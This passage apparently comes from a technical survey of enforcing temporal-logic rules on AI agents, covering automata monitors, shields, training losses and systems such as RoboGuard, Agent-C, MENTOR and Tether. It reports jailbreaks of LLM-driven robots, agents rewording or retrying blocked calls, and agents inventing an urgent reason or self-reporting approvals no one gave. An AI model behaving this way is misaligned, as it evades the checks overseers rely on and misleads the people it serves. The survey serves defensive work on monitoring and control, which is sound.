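Networks trained with only the sequence labels and no rule recognised single images little better than chance, so the rule supplied information that the labels alone did not.

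∂LTLf is fast because it can evaluate "always" and "eventually" for all steps in parallel, while an automaton must process them in order. "Until" still needs a loop over the steps. The task with four kinds of image used only "always" and "eventually", and the other task used "until", which probably explains much of the difference between 0.008 and 1.57 seconds. The consent rule contains "weak until", so ∂LTLf would need the loop for it too. However, the rule's automaton has only three states, so running it takes little compute.

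DeepDFA represents the automaton as one matrix per input symbol, with a 1 wherever that symbol leads from one state to another. In *DeepDFA* (2024), Umili and Capobianco treat the entries as unknown and learn an automaton from example traces. In a second paper called *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) fill in the matrices from a known rule, keep them fixed and train an image classifier through them. They report better results than FuzzyA, NeSyA and conventional sequence networks, and extend the method to agents that learn by trial and error.

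Evidence from real recordings is limited. Manginas and colleagues trained NeSyA to recognise when pairs of people in videos were meeting or moving together. It reached an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best transformer, which had ten times as many parameters. But there were only eight training videos and three test videos, and the scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. They also generated the labels with the automaton, so the labels fitted the rule perfectly. Labels from a company's auditors will sometimes conflict with its formula, and training would then teach the classifier to reproduce the auditors' mistakes.

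### Right verdicts from wrong propositions

A classifier can give the right verdict on every training session even when its propositions don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Suppose a company's audited sessions contain only the first three patterns in this table, and the classifier has learned to recognise consent but never reports its withdrawal.

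| True valuations | Correct label | Verdict from a classifier that never reports *w* |
|---|---|---|
| {c}, {s} | complied | complied |
| {}, {s} | breach | breach |
| {w}, {s} | breach | breach |
| {c}, {w}, {s} | breach | **complied** |

In the first three patterns, no withdrawal follows a consent, so detecting *w* does not affect the verdict. The training loss can therefore fall to zero while the classifier still cannot detect withdrawals. This failure appears only with the fourth pattern, which is the case the rule is meant to handle.

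Adding sessions of the fourth kind would remove this shortcut, but some shortcuts remain no matter how many sessions are added. Suppose each share requires both the customer's consent and a manager's approval at some earlier step. If the classifier labels every approval as a consent and every consent as an approval, all verdicts under this rule stay correct. The swap becomes harmful when the company uses the same classifier for a rule about withdrawing consent, or when an auditor asks which message gave the consent.

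High accuracy on sequences is therefore weak evidence that the classifier gets the propositions right. In Andreoni and colleagues' tests with eight kinds of image, the Gödel version classified 86.2% of sequences correctly but only 19.9% of images. They attribute this to training runs that got stuck because of poor gradients. That is a different problem from a shortcut, but a company that checked only sequence accuracy would miss either one.

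Each of the known remedies has a cost:

- **Labelling some messages directly.** A few labelled consents and approvals are enough to expose a swap. LTLZinc, a benchmark that Andreoni and colleagues adapted, trains its networks on individually labelled images first because otherwise they may not learn the task. This brings back some of the labelling work that the method was meant to avoid.
- **Adding more varied sequences.** A company can write artificial sessions in which a withdrawal follows a consent, though invented messages may not resemble what customers write.
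- **Training under several rules at once.** A second rule that treats consent and approval differently rules out the swap, but someone has to label sessions for that rule too.
- **Restricting the outputs.** If each image shows exactly one activity, the network's probabilities can be forced to add up to 1, which excludes some wrong solutions. The restriction would be false for messages, since a customer can consent and withdraw in the same one.
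- **Training several networks on the same labels.** Where their propositions disagree, the labels haven't settled the meaning. This multiplies the computing cost, and it detects the ambiguity without resolving it.

The company would also need directly labelled messages to check the classifier's calibration, because the session loss rewards accurate probabilities for the verdict, not for each proposition.

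### Training the system that produces the events

The same calculation can train the system that generates a sequence to break the rule less often. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that predict how a business process will continue. The events in a process log already have names, so there is no labelling problem. Training combines the usual loss for predicting the next event with one of two losses computed from the automaton.

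The *local* loss penalises the probability that the next event will make a violation certain. If no consent is in force and the network gives "share the data" a 20% chance of coming next, the penalty for that step is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. For a liveness rule such as the complaint rule, a violation becomes certain only when the session ends with a complaint outstanding. Mezini and colleagues therefore add an end marker to the automaton's alphabet, and the loss penalises the network for ending the session too early.

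The *global* loss has the network generate whole continuations and uses DeepDFA to compute the probability that each one satisfies the rule. Choosing a single event at each step would block the gradient, so the software uses Gumbel-Softmax, which produces a vector with nearly all its weight on one event. In the paper's worked example, three continuations have probabilities of 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02. Their average is 0.33, so the loss is −ln 0.33, or about 1.11. The global loss works for any LTLf formula but takes more computation, because the network has to generate complete sequences throughout training.

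Mezini and colleagues tested both losses on three real event logs after replacing 10% to 40% of the events in the training data with random ones. The table shows the share of predictions that satisfied the rules when 40% of the events were replaced.

| Event log | Usual loss only | With the global loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 58.9% | 99.8% |
| BPI Challenge 2013 | 90.5% | 100% |
| BPI Challenge 2020 | 79.6% | 100% |

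The local loss raised the figure for the Sepsis log to 98.8%, and the predictions stayed about as similar to the real continuations as before. The conditions were favourable, though, because Mezini and colleagues extracted the rules from the test data and removed every trace that broke one of them before adding the noise. The rules were therefore certain to fit the cases used to measure success.

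Results for agents are more mixed. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained two kinds of transformer, including a Trajectory Transformer, on recorded journeys through a grid containing bombs. Training with the automaton's loss raised the Trajectory Transformer's compliance with the rule "never enter a bomb cell" from 35.3% to 49.9% of journeys. When the rule also required the agent to reach a goal, compliance rose only from 1.8% to 4.7%.

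The second kind, a Decision Transformer, went from 0% to 100% under both rules. It predicts only actions, so it needed a separate learned model of how the grid responds. Under the rule that mentioned only bombs, it reached a goal in half of the training runs, because avoiding bombs was enough to satisfy the formula. The experiments are preliminary and used at most three runs per setting for this model. Ansarifard and colleagues have no explanation yet for the large difference between the two.

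### A rule in the loss and a rule at run time

A training loss makes violations less likely, but it doesn't check individual actions after training ends. The Trajectory Transformer still entered a bomb cell in 47% of journeys. Even the 99.8% compliance rate on the Sepsis log would mean about 20 violations in 10,000 sessions. A monitor that checks each proposed share can hold back any breach it detects, however unlikely training made it.

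The loss has some advantages over a run-time monitor. It can encourage an assistant to answer every complaint, whereas a monitor can't detect a violation of that rule until the session ends. It also adds no work at run time. And it can make an assistant less likely to propose unlawful shares, which a run-time check that only blocks actions doesn't do.

A company can use the same compiled automaton in the training loss and then to check the trained assistant's actions. After this training, the check should block fewer actions. This approach is safest when code determines exactly which propositions are true. If a neural classifier does this during training, the assistant may learn wordings that break the rules but that the classifier misreads, and a monitor using the same classifier would fail to block them.

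## Acting on the automaton's verdict

To prevent a breach, the software that runs the assistant's tools has to check the automaton before each call. If adding *s* to the current labels would move the automaton to V ("violated"), the software blocks the call. The automaton then reads the valuation without *s*, because no data has left the company. At step 5 of the five-step conversation, it reads {} and stays in N, so the trace still satisfies the rule.

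Withholding always works for this rule. Every transition from N or Y to V has *s* in its valuation, and only the assistant can cause *s*. The customer controls *c* and *w*, but nothing the customer writes can break the rule in a step without *s*.

Many agents can propose several calls at once, so the software must finish with one call before it tests the next. Under the "fresh consent" reading, each consent covers a single share. If the software tested two simultaneous shares against the same state, both would pass, although the first should have used up the consent.

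### What halting and editing can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt a program can enforce only safety rules. When a run breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt it after finitely many steps. Its decision depends only on those steps, so it would also halt every other run that begins the same way. If one of those runs would have obeyed the rule, the monitor halts it by mistake. The monitor can therefore avoid mistakes only if every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning with no compliant continuation, which is the definition of a safety rule.

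However, halting the assistant can't enforce every safety rule. The rule that a company must grant access to personal data within 30 days is a safety rule, but halting the assistant on day 29 doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

Blocking also fails for the complaint rule, **G(p → F a)**. After the valuation {p}, a complaint is outstanding until the assistant acknowledges it. Blocking can only remove actions, so it can't produce the acknowledgement. If the software blocks everything the assistant does, the trace continues {p}, {}, {}, … and breaks the rule when the session ends. The same happens if the software blocks nothing and the assistant ignores the complaint.

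Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the theory with *edit automata*, which can suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. Withholding a share is an example of suppression. Their definition of enforcement requires that a monitor's output always obey the rule and that runs that already obey it pass through essentially unchanged. Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety rules in this sense, by holding back a program's actions until the whole sequence satisfies the rule and then releasing them together.

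When a customer complains, the software can insert a standard acknowledgement itself. Holding back doesn't help, because the customer has already sent the complaint. The rule sets no deadline for the acknowledgement, but sending it in the same turn as the complaint is safer than waiting until the assistant tries to close the session, since the customer may close the browser first. Inserting also works only for actions that software can complete alone, so the software can acknowledge a complaint but probably can't resolve one.

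### Shields

Some violations become unavoidable before they happen, and then a check of the next state comes too late. A *shield* replaces any action that would lead to such a point. Engineers compute it by treating the interaction as a game. At each step the environment moves first, for example when the user sends a message, and the system then replies. The computation finds the states from which the system can avoid a violation forever:

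1. Put every state except "violated" into a set W.
2. Remove each state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system without a reply leading back into W.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

In symbols, each round replaces W with

**{q ∈ W : for every e there is a u with δ(q, e ∪ u) ∈ W}**

where *e* contains the propositions that the environment makes true, *u* contains those that the system makes true, and δ is the transition table. If the start state remains in W, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to states in W, and each of those states offers at least one. For the consent rule, N and Y both remain after the first round, because the assistant can always reply without sharing.

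If the start state drops out, no shield exists. Suppose a company has two rules for its assistant:

- acknowledge every complaint in the next turn, **G(p → X a)**;
- send nothing once the user says stop, **G(x → G ¬m)**, where *x* means "the user says stop" and *m* means "the assistant sends a message".

An acknowledgement is a message, so *a* never occurs without *m*. The table shows how the states drop out.

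| State | Move by the user that leaves no good reply | Round |
|---|---|---|
| acknowledgement due | says stop | 1 |
| stopped, acknowledgement due | any move | 1 |
| stopped, nothing due | complains | 2 |
| nothing due (the start state) | complains | 2 |

When the user complains in turn 1 and says "stop" in turn 2, the system breaks the second rule if it acknowledges the complaint in turn 2 and the first rule if it stays silent. Acknowledging the complaint in turn 1 doesn't help, because the first rule requires an acknowledgement in the next turn.

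A consistency check would miss this conflict because a conversation without complaints satisfies both formulas. The conflict appears only when the computation lets the user choose the worst possible messages. The company can fix it by deciding which rule has priority. If "stop" has priority, the first rule becomes **G(p → X(a ∨ O x))**, where O means "now or at some earlier step". All four states then remain in W.

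### When refusing to act is unsafe

For a customer service assistant, silence is usually a safe reply, but for a moving car it may cause a crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), train a guardrail for such cases, where the states are too numerous to list. A small language model reads a text description of the situation and estimates how close the system would come to failure if it did its best to stay safe from then on. In symbols, it estimates

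**max over policies of (min over time of the distance to failure)**

If the estimate for a proposed action is zero or less, the software replaces the action with the one that has the highest estimate.

In a simulated car that had to steer around obstacles, this guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-4o, prompted for the same task without extra training, succeeded in 31.7% and failed in 68.2%. A guardrail with direct access to the simulator's state succeeded in 85.2%.

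Pandya and colleagues also tested a guard that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Its success rate was no higher than the unguarded agents'. Adding a recovery policy barely raised the success rate, because the guard checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to steer away.

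Unlike a shield computed from an automaton, a learned guardrail has no proof of correctness. One such guardrail flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery attempts failed.

### Robots directed by language models

In *SafeTap* (2026), Rodríguez and Sánchez computed an exact shield for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translated instructions such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that specified gait, speed, turning and posture. Another 20 bits described the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. The rules included a speed limit on slippery ground, a ban on galloping up steep slopes, and a requirement that the robot eventually switch to a walk after a disturbance. A shield can enforce even this "eventually" rule because it can choose the walking gait itself.

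They ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps on each of four robot designs. The table gives the total number of violations.

| Source of the instructions | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model as planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, told why the shield corrected it | 356 | 0 |

The shield took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. The reported time for the language model, 3.6 milliseconds, seems far too short for a call to a hosted model, so the figures don't show that the complete system could run within the limit.

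The zeros are expected when the theory's assumptions hold, so they mainly confirm that the software works. In the simulator, the shield received correct readings of slope and terrain, and the slope never changed by more than two levels per step. A real sensor might report ice as dry ground, and the shield would then permit a speed that the rule forbids. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave uncertain perception and tests on a physical robot for later work.

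*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which has run on a physical robot. Its designers give it general rules in English, such as "do not physically harm anyone". As the robot explores, a separate language model uses a map of the objects and places found so far to turn the rules into LTL formulas about them, such as **G ¬goto(person_1)**. This model is never given the user's instructions, which makes it harder for a malicious user to manipulate. An automaton then checks the planner's proposed actions against the formulas. If the plan fails this check, the system follows the safety formulas instead.

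The tests used jailbreaks that asked the robot to cause harm, such as by blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the attack success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every harmless task. On a wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. If the 35 attacks were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8% with RoboGuard. The uncertainty is larger because the attacks were rewordings of only seven requests.

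The guarantee holds only relative to the generated formulas. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote them, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Even a formula that they present as correct is too weak. The model reasons that the robot must leave a doorway immediately, but writes

**G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))**

Because the proposition describes a command rather than the robot's position, a robot that drives to the doorway and then inspects something from there satisfies the formula while blocking the doorway.

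RoboGuard also needs an accurate, current map. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained no people, so no formula prohibited the plan, and the robot explored. Once the robot detected someone, a new formula blocked the collision. If the camera had missed the person, there would have been no formula to block the collision.

### Responding to a predicted violation

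A shield needs a model of what the environment can do, and nobody has a complete one for open-ended conversations or tasks. The software can instead estimate the risk of a violation and try to steer the agent away from it. Before each action, the system built by Alamdari and colleagues samples several continuations of the agent's behaviour over the next three steps and runs the monitor on each. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that break a rule, and the system intervenes if that share reaches a threshold.

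They compared three interventions:

| Intervention | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | draws five actions from the agent and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations | all five may break a rule |
| Reprompting | puts the remaining formula into the prompt in plain English and tells the agent to double-check | the agent may ignore the reminder |
| Substitution | takes the action from a copy of the model that knows the rules but not the task | the action may not advance the task |

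Reprompting uses the monitor's state directly. In one environment, for example, an agent that enters a room has to look around at the next step. Once it has entered, the remaining formula contains that duty, so the reminder can be much shorter than the full list of rules.

The agents delivered five packages by truck, cooked a meal or mixed paint, with 40 runs for each method in each environment. Even without an intervention, they received the rules at every step. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations, but the reduction varied in size and no single method was reliably best. Alamdari and colleagues report the violation rates only in charts. They found no significant loss of task performance, measured by the reward for deliveries or progress.

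None of the three interventions guarantees compliance, because the system doesn't block a replacement action that also breaks a rule. For the consent rule, a company could use one of them to keep the assistant productive and still check the final call against the automaton.

If a violation has a 10% chance of occurring, a predictor that samples five continuations would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The continuations also include no new input, so they leave out events such as a customer withdrawing consent. Sampling five continuations of three steps each takes 15 extra model calls before every action.

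Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, do most of this work before deployment. They record an agent's behaviour, reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, and count how often each combination of facts follows another. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. In their kitchen example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Of 184 recorded steps from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", 31 led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of about 17%. The software uses such probabilities to compute the chance that the agent will never reach the forbidden state, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

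For rules with a deadline, the software combines the chain with an automaton that counts down. For example, when a traffic light turns yellow, the automaton starts at 100 control cycles and enters its violated state if the count reaches zero before the car stops. The chain predicts the car's behaviour, and the automaton records the part of the history that matters for the rule.

Wang and colleagues tested stopping and reprompting on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

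| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reprompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Reprompting was safer and more productive than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. Stopping at 0.9 gave the fewest unsafe runs, but about 87% of runs then avoided unsafe behaviour without completing the task. That may be acceptable where a violation could injure someone. For most other tasks, reprompting seems the better first response.

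The software can calculate the probabilities in advance and look them up, which cuts the time per decision from about 430 milliseconds to under 50 with up to 32 states. However, the chain describes the agent that produced the recordings, so the estimates can become wrong if a new model, or even the interventions themselves, change the agent's behaviour.

The estimates were also rough to begin with. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, but their statistical guarantee for household tasks requires between 530 and about 100,000. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. If the agent becomes careless after several failed attempts, for example, and none of the facts reflects those failures, more recordings won't correct the estimate.

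### Over-blocking

When the labels are correct, the consent check never blocks a lawful share, because it withholds a call only when the call itself would break the rule. Wrong labels can make it block lawful shares. Enforcement in general, however, can be too strict even when every label is correct.

Prediction is one cause of unnecessary interventions, because the software acts against violations that might never have happened. In tests of Wang and colleagues' method on driving software, the false-alarm rate on safe runs was zero at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5, and 100% at 0.7. But the 0.3 threshold gave less than one second of warning in three of the seven dangerous scenarios.

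A shield can be too strict because it is designed for the worst the environment could do. When Rodríguez and Sánchez gave their robot odd instructions such as "show us how nervous you are", its average speed setting fell from 10.95 without the shield to 7.08 with it. The shield's intervention rate was about 7%. If that is a share of steps, the shield made roughly 11,000 corrections in 160,000 steps, whereas the unshielded robot committed only 123 violations in a test of the same length. A shield has to act before a violation and may need several corrections to prevent one, but the gap is large enough that narrower rules might have kept the robot just as safe while slowing it less.

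Blocking one action can break another rule or confuse the agent. If the software silently blocks the assistant from sharing data, the assistant may tell the customer that it sent the data. The software should therefore return an error that states what it blocked and why.

### Agents that try again

An agent that receives an error may repeat the call. If code determines *s* exactly and the automaton is still in N, every repetition gets the same error, so retrying uses computing time but doesn't cause a breach. If the guard relies on sampling or a classifier, each resampled or reworded attempt might get through.

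An AI system repeats blocked actions less often when it is told why they were blocked. In Rodríguez and Sánchez's longer tests, the planner repeated unsafe proposals an average of 42 times per robot design. When a second language model explained each correction to the planner, the average fell to 17. For the consent rule, an explanation could prompt the assistant to ask the customer for consent, which is what the company wants.

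The same explanation could help an agent, or someone trying to manipulate it, find a way around the rule. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's inputs and outputs succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, and those who could also see its formulas and map succeeded in 5.2%. An assistant that knows it needs consent might press the customer with leading questions until the classifier labels a reply as consent. A company can limit this by handing the conversation to a person after, say, three blocked calls. The same monitor can enforce that limit as another rule, because a finite automaton can count up to a fixed number.

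### Actions outside the monitored interface

All these methods depend on the software checking every action before it takes effect, which security engineers call *complete mediation*. If the assistant can also send emails, run code with internet access, or save files to a folder that another program uploads, it could share the customer's data without calling the sharing tool. The automaton would then never receive *s*, and the trace it reads would still obey the rule.

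Adding a detector for each route is fragile because someone has to think of every route. It is better to give only the enforcement software the password for the outside firm's system and to block all other outgoing connections by default. A call that bypasses the check then fails because it has no access, even if no one anticipated that route. Emails and other permitted messages still need a labeller that recognises personal data in text.

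The company also has to decide what happens if the enforcement software crashes. Under the consent rule, the system should stop sharing data, because withholding it is always safe. The same design would fail the game computation for the car, which has to keep steering and would need a separate backup controller.

People take some actions that the software can't block. Pandya and colleagues tested their guardrail by having it advise a driver played by another language model. Its advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. When the driver was instructed to listen only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. If a human employee can send a customer's file by hand, the monitor can warn them, but only restricting the employee's own access can prevent them from sharing it.

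## Tests on tool-using agents

When an agent can act only through software tools, its log contains many of the facts needed to check a temporal rule. A refund call has a fixed name and fields, and a customer look-up returns either a user ID or an error. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 enforce rules on such agents. All four check the recorded actions with exact software, but they differ widely in how they handle what people say and mean.

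### One call through Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues tested their system, Agent-C, on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer. Agent-C's rule language has five predicates. *Before* requires an earlier tool call, *After* requires a later one, *Seq* requires two calls in a given order, *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call. The conditions can compare arguments, results and values in a database.

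One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has identified the customer who placed it. In first-order LTL, the rule would be

**G ∀o (d(o) → O i(owner(o)))**

where d(o) means that the agent opens order o, i(u) means that a look-up by email or by name and postcode finds user u, and O means "now or at some earlier step".

In one test, a customer gives his name, postcode and order number and asks to exchange two kettles. The agent, running on the small open model Qwen3-8B, tries to open the order at once. Agent-C handles the call as follows:

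1. The model writes the tool's name and then the order number. Software keeps the text within the grammar of tool calls and checks the type of each argument.
2. When the call is complete, functions supplied by the tool's developers read the order's owner from the database without changing anything.
3. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. It then asks Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, whether any continuation satisfies the rules.
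4. None does, because no look-up came first. Agent-C deletes the call, and the model has to write something else. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message that the model reads on its next turn.
5. The model proposes a look-up by name and postcode. Z3 finds a possible continuation, so the tool runs and its result joins the trace. The agent may now open the order if the result matches the order's owner.

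Agent-C therefore rejects a call under the same condition that makes a three-valued monitor report "violated". It needs no automaton, but each check concerns the whole trace, though Z3 reuses earlier work to save time. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 confirms that a continuation exists, so if Z3 reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, the agent has to try again.

Deleting part of a call requires access to the model's probabilities for each next piece of text, which commercial providers don't fully expose. With commercial models, Agent-C instead discards the whole output and prompts the model again. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods with Qwen3-8B. Every run followed the policy with both methods, but the agent completed 42.1% of the shop tasks with partial deletion and 36.5% with full retries.

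### Why rules can use only earlier results

Agent-C's rules may refer to the results of earlier calls, but not to the result of the proposed call or any later one. Suppose a rule prohibited searches that return another customer's record. The check runs before the search, when the result is still unknown, so Z3 could satisfy the rule by choosing a harmless value for the result. Every search would pass the check, including those that then return another customer's record.

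Kamath and colleagues also rely on this restriction to prove that if a session ends normally, its trace complied with the rules at every step. When a tool's result joins the trace, no rule mentions that result yet, so adding it can't make a compliant trace break the rules. If the agent stops before fulfilling a duty, Agent-C marks the session as ending in error, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

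Negation can make a rule depend on future results. *Before* refers to earlier calls, but its negation requires that a call occur, possibly later, without the necessary earlier call. The language therefore bans conditions on results or database values inside a negated *Before* and inside *Seq*.

Rule writers can often avoid the problem by having the rule read the database before the call, as Agent-C does for the order's owner. This works only if no other program changes the data between the read and the call, as Kamath and colleagues assume. If a customer withdrew consent on a settings page in between, the sharing would still go ahead.

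### Agent-C's results

The table gives percentages without and with Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model | Shop: followed policy | Shop: completed | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
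| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |

Enforcement helped the weaker model most. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit to an unguarded agent that reaches the right result by a forbidden route. With Agent-C, the same agent has to find a permitted route, and it often does.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. On the 17 of these tasks set in a shop, unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy 23.5% of the time and completed the harmful request 29.4% of the time. With Agent-C, the figures were 100% and 0%. The unguarded model's reported overall conformance of 77.4% matches an average over all 199 tasks, so these few hostile tasks lower it considerably.

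With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B's average time on ordinary tasks rose 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. Smaller models slowed down more. Qwen3-8B's average time on shop tasks rose from 149 to 331 seconds. Some of the extra time may come from longer conversations in which the agent gets further with the task.

The shop's rules also require the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes an order, but ordinary tool calls don't record this. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called *action_confirmed* that enters the customer's approval in the trace. The supervised agent calls this tool itself, so it does the labelling for this proposition. If it calls the tool after taking "I suppose you could cancel it" for a yes, or without asking the customer at all, the trace still shows an approval and Agent-C allows the cancellation.

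### Contracts compiled to automata

ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, is the closest of the four systems to the classic design. It compiles each rule from LTLf into a DFA and uses no language model during checking. Each rule is a *contract* made up of two formulas, an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep. For example, a contract might assume that an authorisation service supplies valid information and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

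The contract has one of three values after each step:

- *idle* if the assumption has failed for good;
- *fail* if the guarantee has failed for good and the assumption has not;
- *active* otherwise.

This division helps an auditor tell whether the service or the agent was at fault. In either case, ContrAgent blocks the action before it runs, since continuing would be unsafe.

ContrAgent's propositions are fixed tests of calls, results, permissions and counters. It can also test whether a message matches a text pattern, so a rule can cover what customers say. But like SpecGuard's matchers, these patterns miss any wording that no one anticipated.

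The same automaton can check calls before they run and score finished sessions. Xiao and colleagues prove that, when a safety guarantee's assumption holds, a finished trace violates the guarantee if and only if some earlier part of the trace already did. The live check therefore catches every breach of such a rule that an audit would find. However, a guarantee like the complaint rule can fail only when the session ends.

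A company could also use the scores of finished sessions to train the agent, rewarding it for each rule it keeps. A score over several rules is more informative than a single pass or fail, but the agent can learn to exploit gaps in the facts used for scoring. If the agent itself reports whether the customer approved, it can raise its score by reporting approvals that no one gave.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, some for live checking and some for scoring recorded sessions. They describe its accuracy as competitive with that of LLM judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails, and its delay per call as orders of magnitude lower. They also claim that anyone can reproduce its verdicts.

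### Advice after a block

An agent that learns only that its call is forbidden may get stuck. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe a shield, also called MENTOR, that suggests a permitted call as well. Their running example is a company's travel manual with three rules:

- check the distance before any booking;
- book no flight for a trip under 500 km;
- book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

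An employee asks for a business class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

| The agent proposes | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|
| booking a train | blocks it and suggests checking the distance |
| checking the distance | allows it; the result is 700 km, and a reminder lists the booking as still due |
| booking a business class flight | blocks it and suggests the same flight in economy |
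| booking an economy flight | allows it, and the agent may now end the task |

MENTOR expresses rules about the order of tool calls in linear temporal logic (LTL) on finite traces. Each route has its own copy of the rules, so that a distance check for one trip doesn't permit a booking for another. MENTOR uses the Z3 solver to check conditions on arguments, such as the travel class, and Z3 can also find a permitted value when the proposed one breaks a condition.

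Like the shields described earlier, MENTOR treats the session as a game. Its game is played on a finite graph in which each node holds the formulas that the rest of the session must satisfy, so the graph functions as a DFA built by progression. MENTOR then marks the tool calls that would make a violation unavoidable and those that would bring an unmet duty closer to completion.

The system can also put some pressure on an agent to do what a liveness rule requires. It refuses to let the agent end the task while a duty is outstanding, and with each refusal it suggests a useful next call, though it can't force the agent to make that call. In the main tests, it stopped refusing after 25 calls so that sessions would not run indefinitely.

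For open models, MENTOR can change the probabilities of the next piece of text within a tool call. It sets forbidden continuations to zero and adds 0.5 × *b* to helpful ones, where *b* starts at 1 and grows with each step on which the agent does not make the helpful call. If a helpful continuation has a probability of 0.1 and nothing is forbidden, its new probability is (0.1 + 0.5) / 1.5, or 40%. After one more step without progress, it would be (0.1 + 1) / 2, or 55%.

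### MENTOR's labeller and results

MENTOR uses a language model to label inputs that it cannot parse exactly. Before the first tool call, the model converts the employee's request into fields such as destination, class and urgency. Later, it sorts free-text tool results into a few categories, such as "500 km or more".

The urgency field matters because unguarded agents often made up an urgent reason after the booking tool returned a message that business class required one. A check of the booking call alone would accept the made-up reason because it is in the right field. MENTOR compares the call with the label from the employee's own request and blocks the call.

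Anand and colleagues measure the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeed. This is strict, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would pass all five only 59% of the time if the attempts were independent. The table shows results for AgentOrca, a benchmark from another team, when MENTOR delivers its advice as text.

| Model | Bank: without → with MENTOR | Healthcare: without → with MENTOR |
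|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 76% | 0% → 85% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% → 80% | 15% → 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% → 80% | 23% → 92% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82% → 90% | 87% → 92% |

Changing the text probabilities instead gave smaller improvements for all four models. It helped more on Anand and colleagues' own benchmark, MANTRA, where Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to act on written advice. On MANTRA's airline tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 34% to 61%. On its shop tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose only from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error.

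Using GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the most expensive model tested, added between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents to the cost of each MANTRA task, and Anand and colleagues call the added delay negligible. Open models were poor labellers without extra training, but a small one trained on GPT-4.1's labels from one field did well in others. The researchers judged labellers by how well the shielded agent performed, so it remains unclear how accurately each proposition was labelled.

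### Facts from system calls

A coding agent can run any command, and the command's text may reveal little about its effects. A script with a harmless name can read a secret file and send it away. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the operating system to find out what each command does. Its software runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, records every file that it opens and every connection that it attempts, and holds back outgoing requests. If the policy allows all these actions, the software makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

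The rules are not written in temporal logic. Tether attaches a security label to each file and to the agent's working memory, and each action updates the labels. Suppose an agent may upload public files but not the company's server inventory:

1. The agent uploads a status report. The report is public, so Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but the report now carries the label "sensitive".
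3. The agent runs the same upload command as in step 1, and Tether blocks it.

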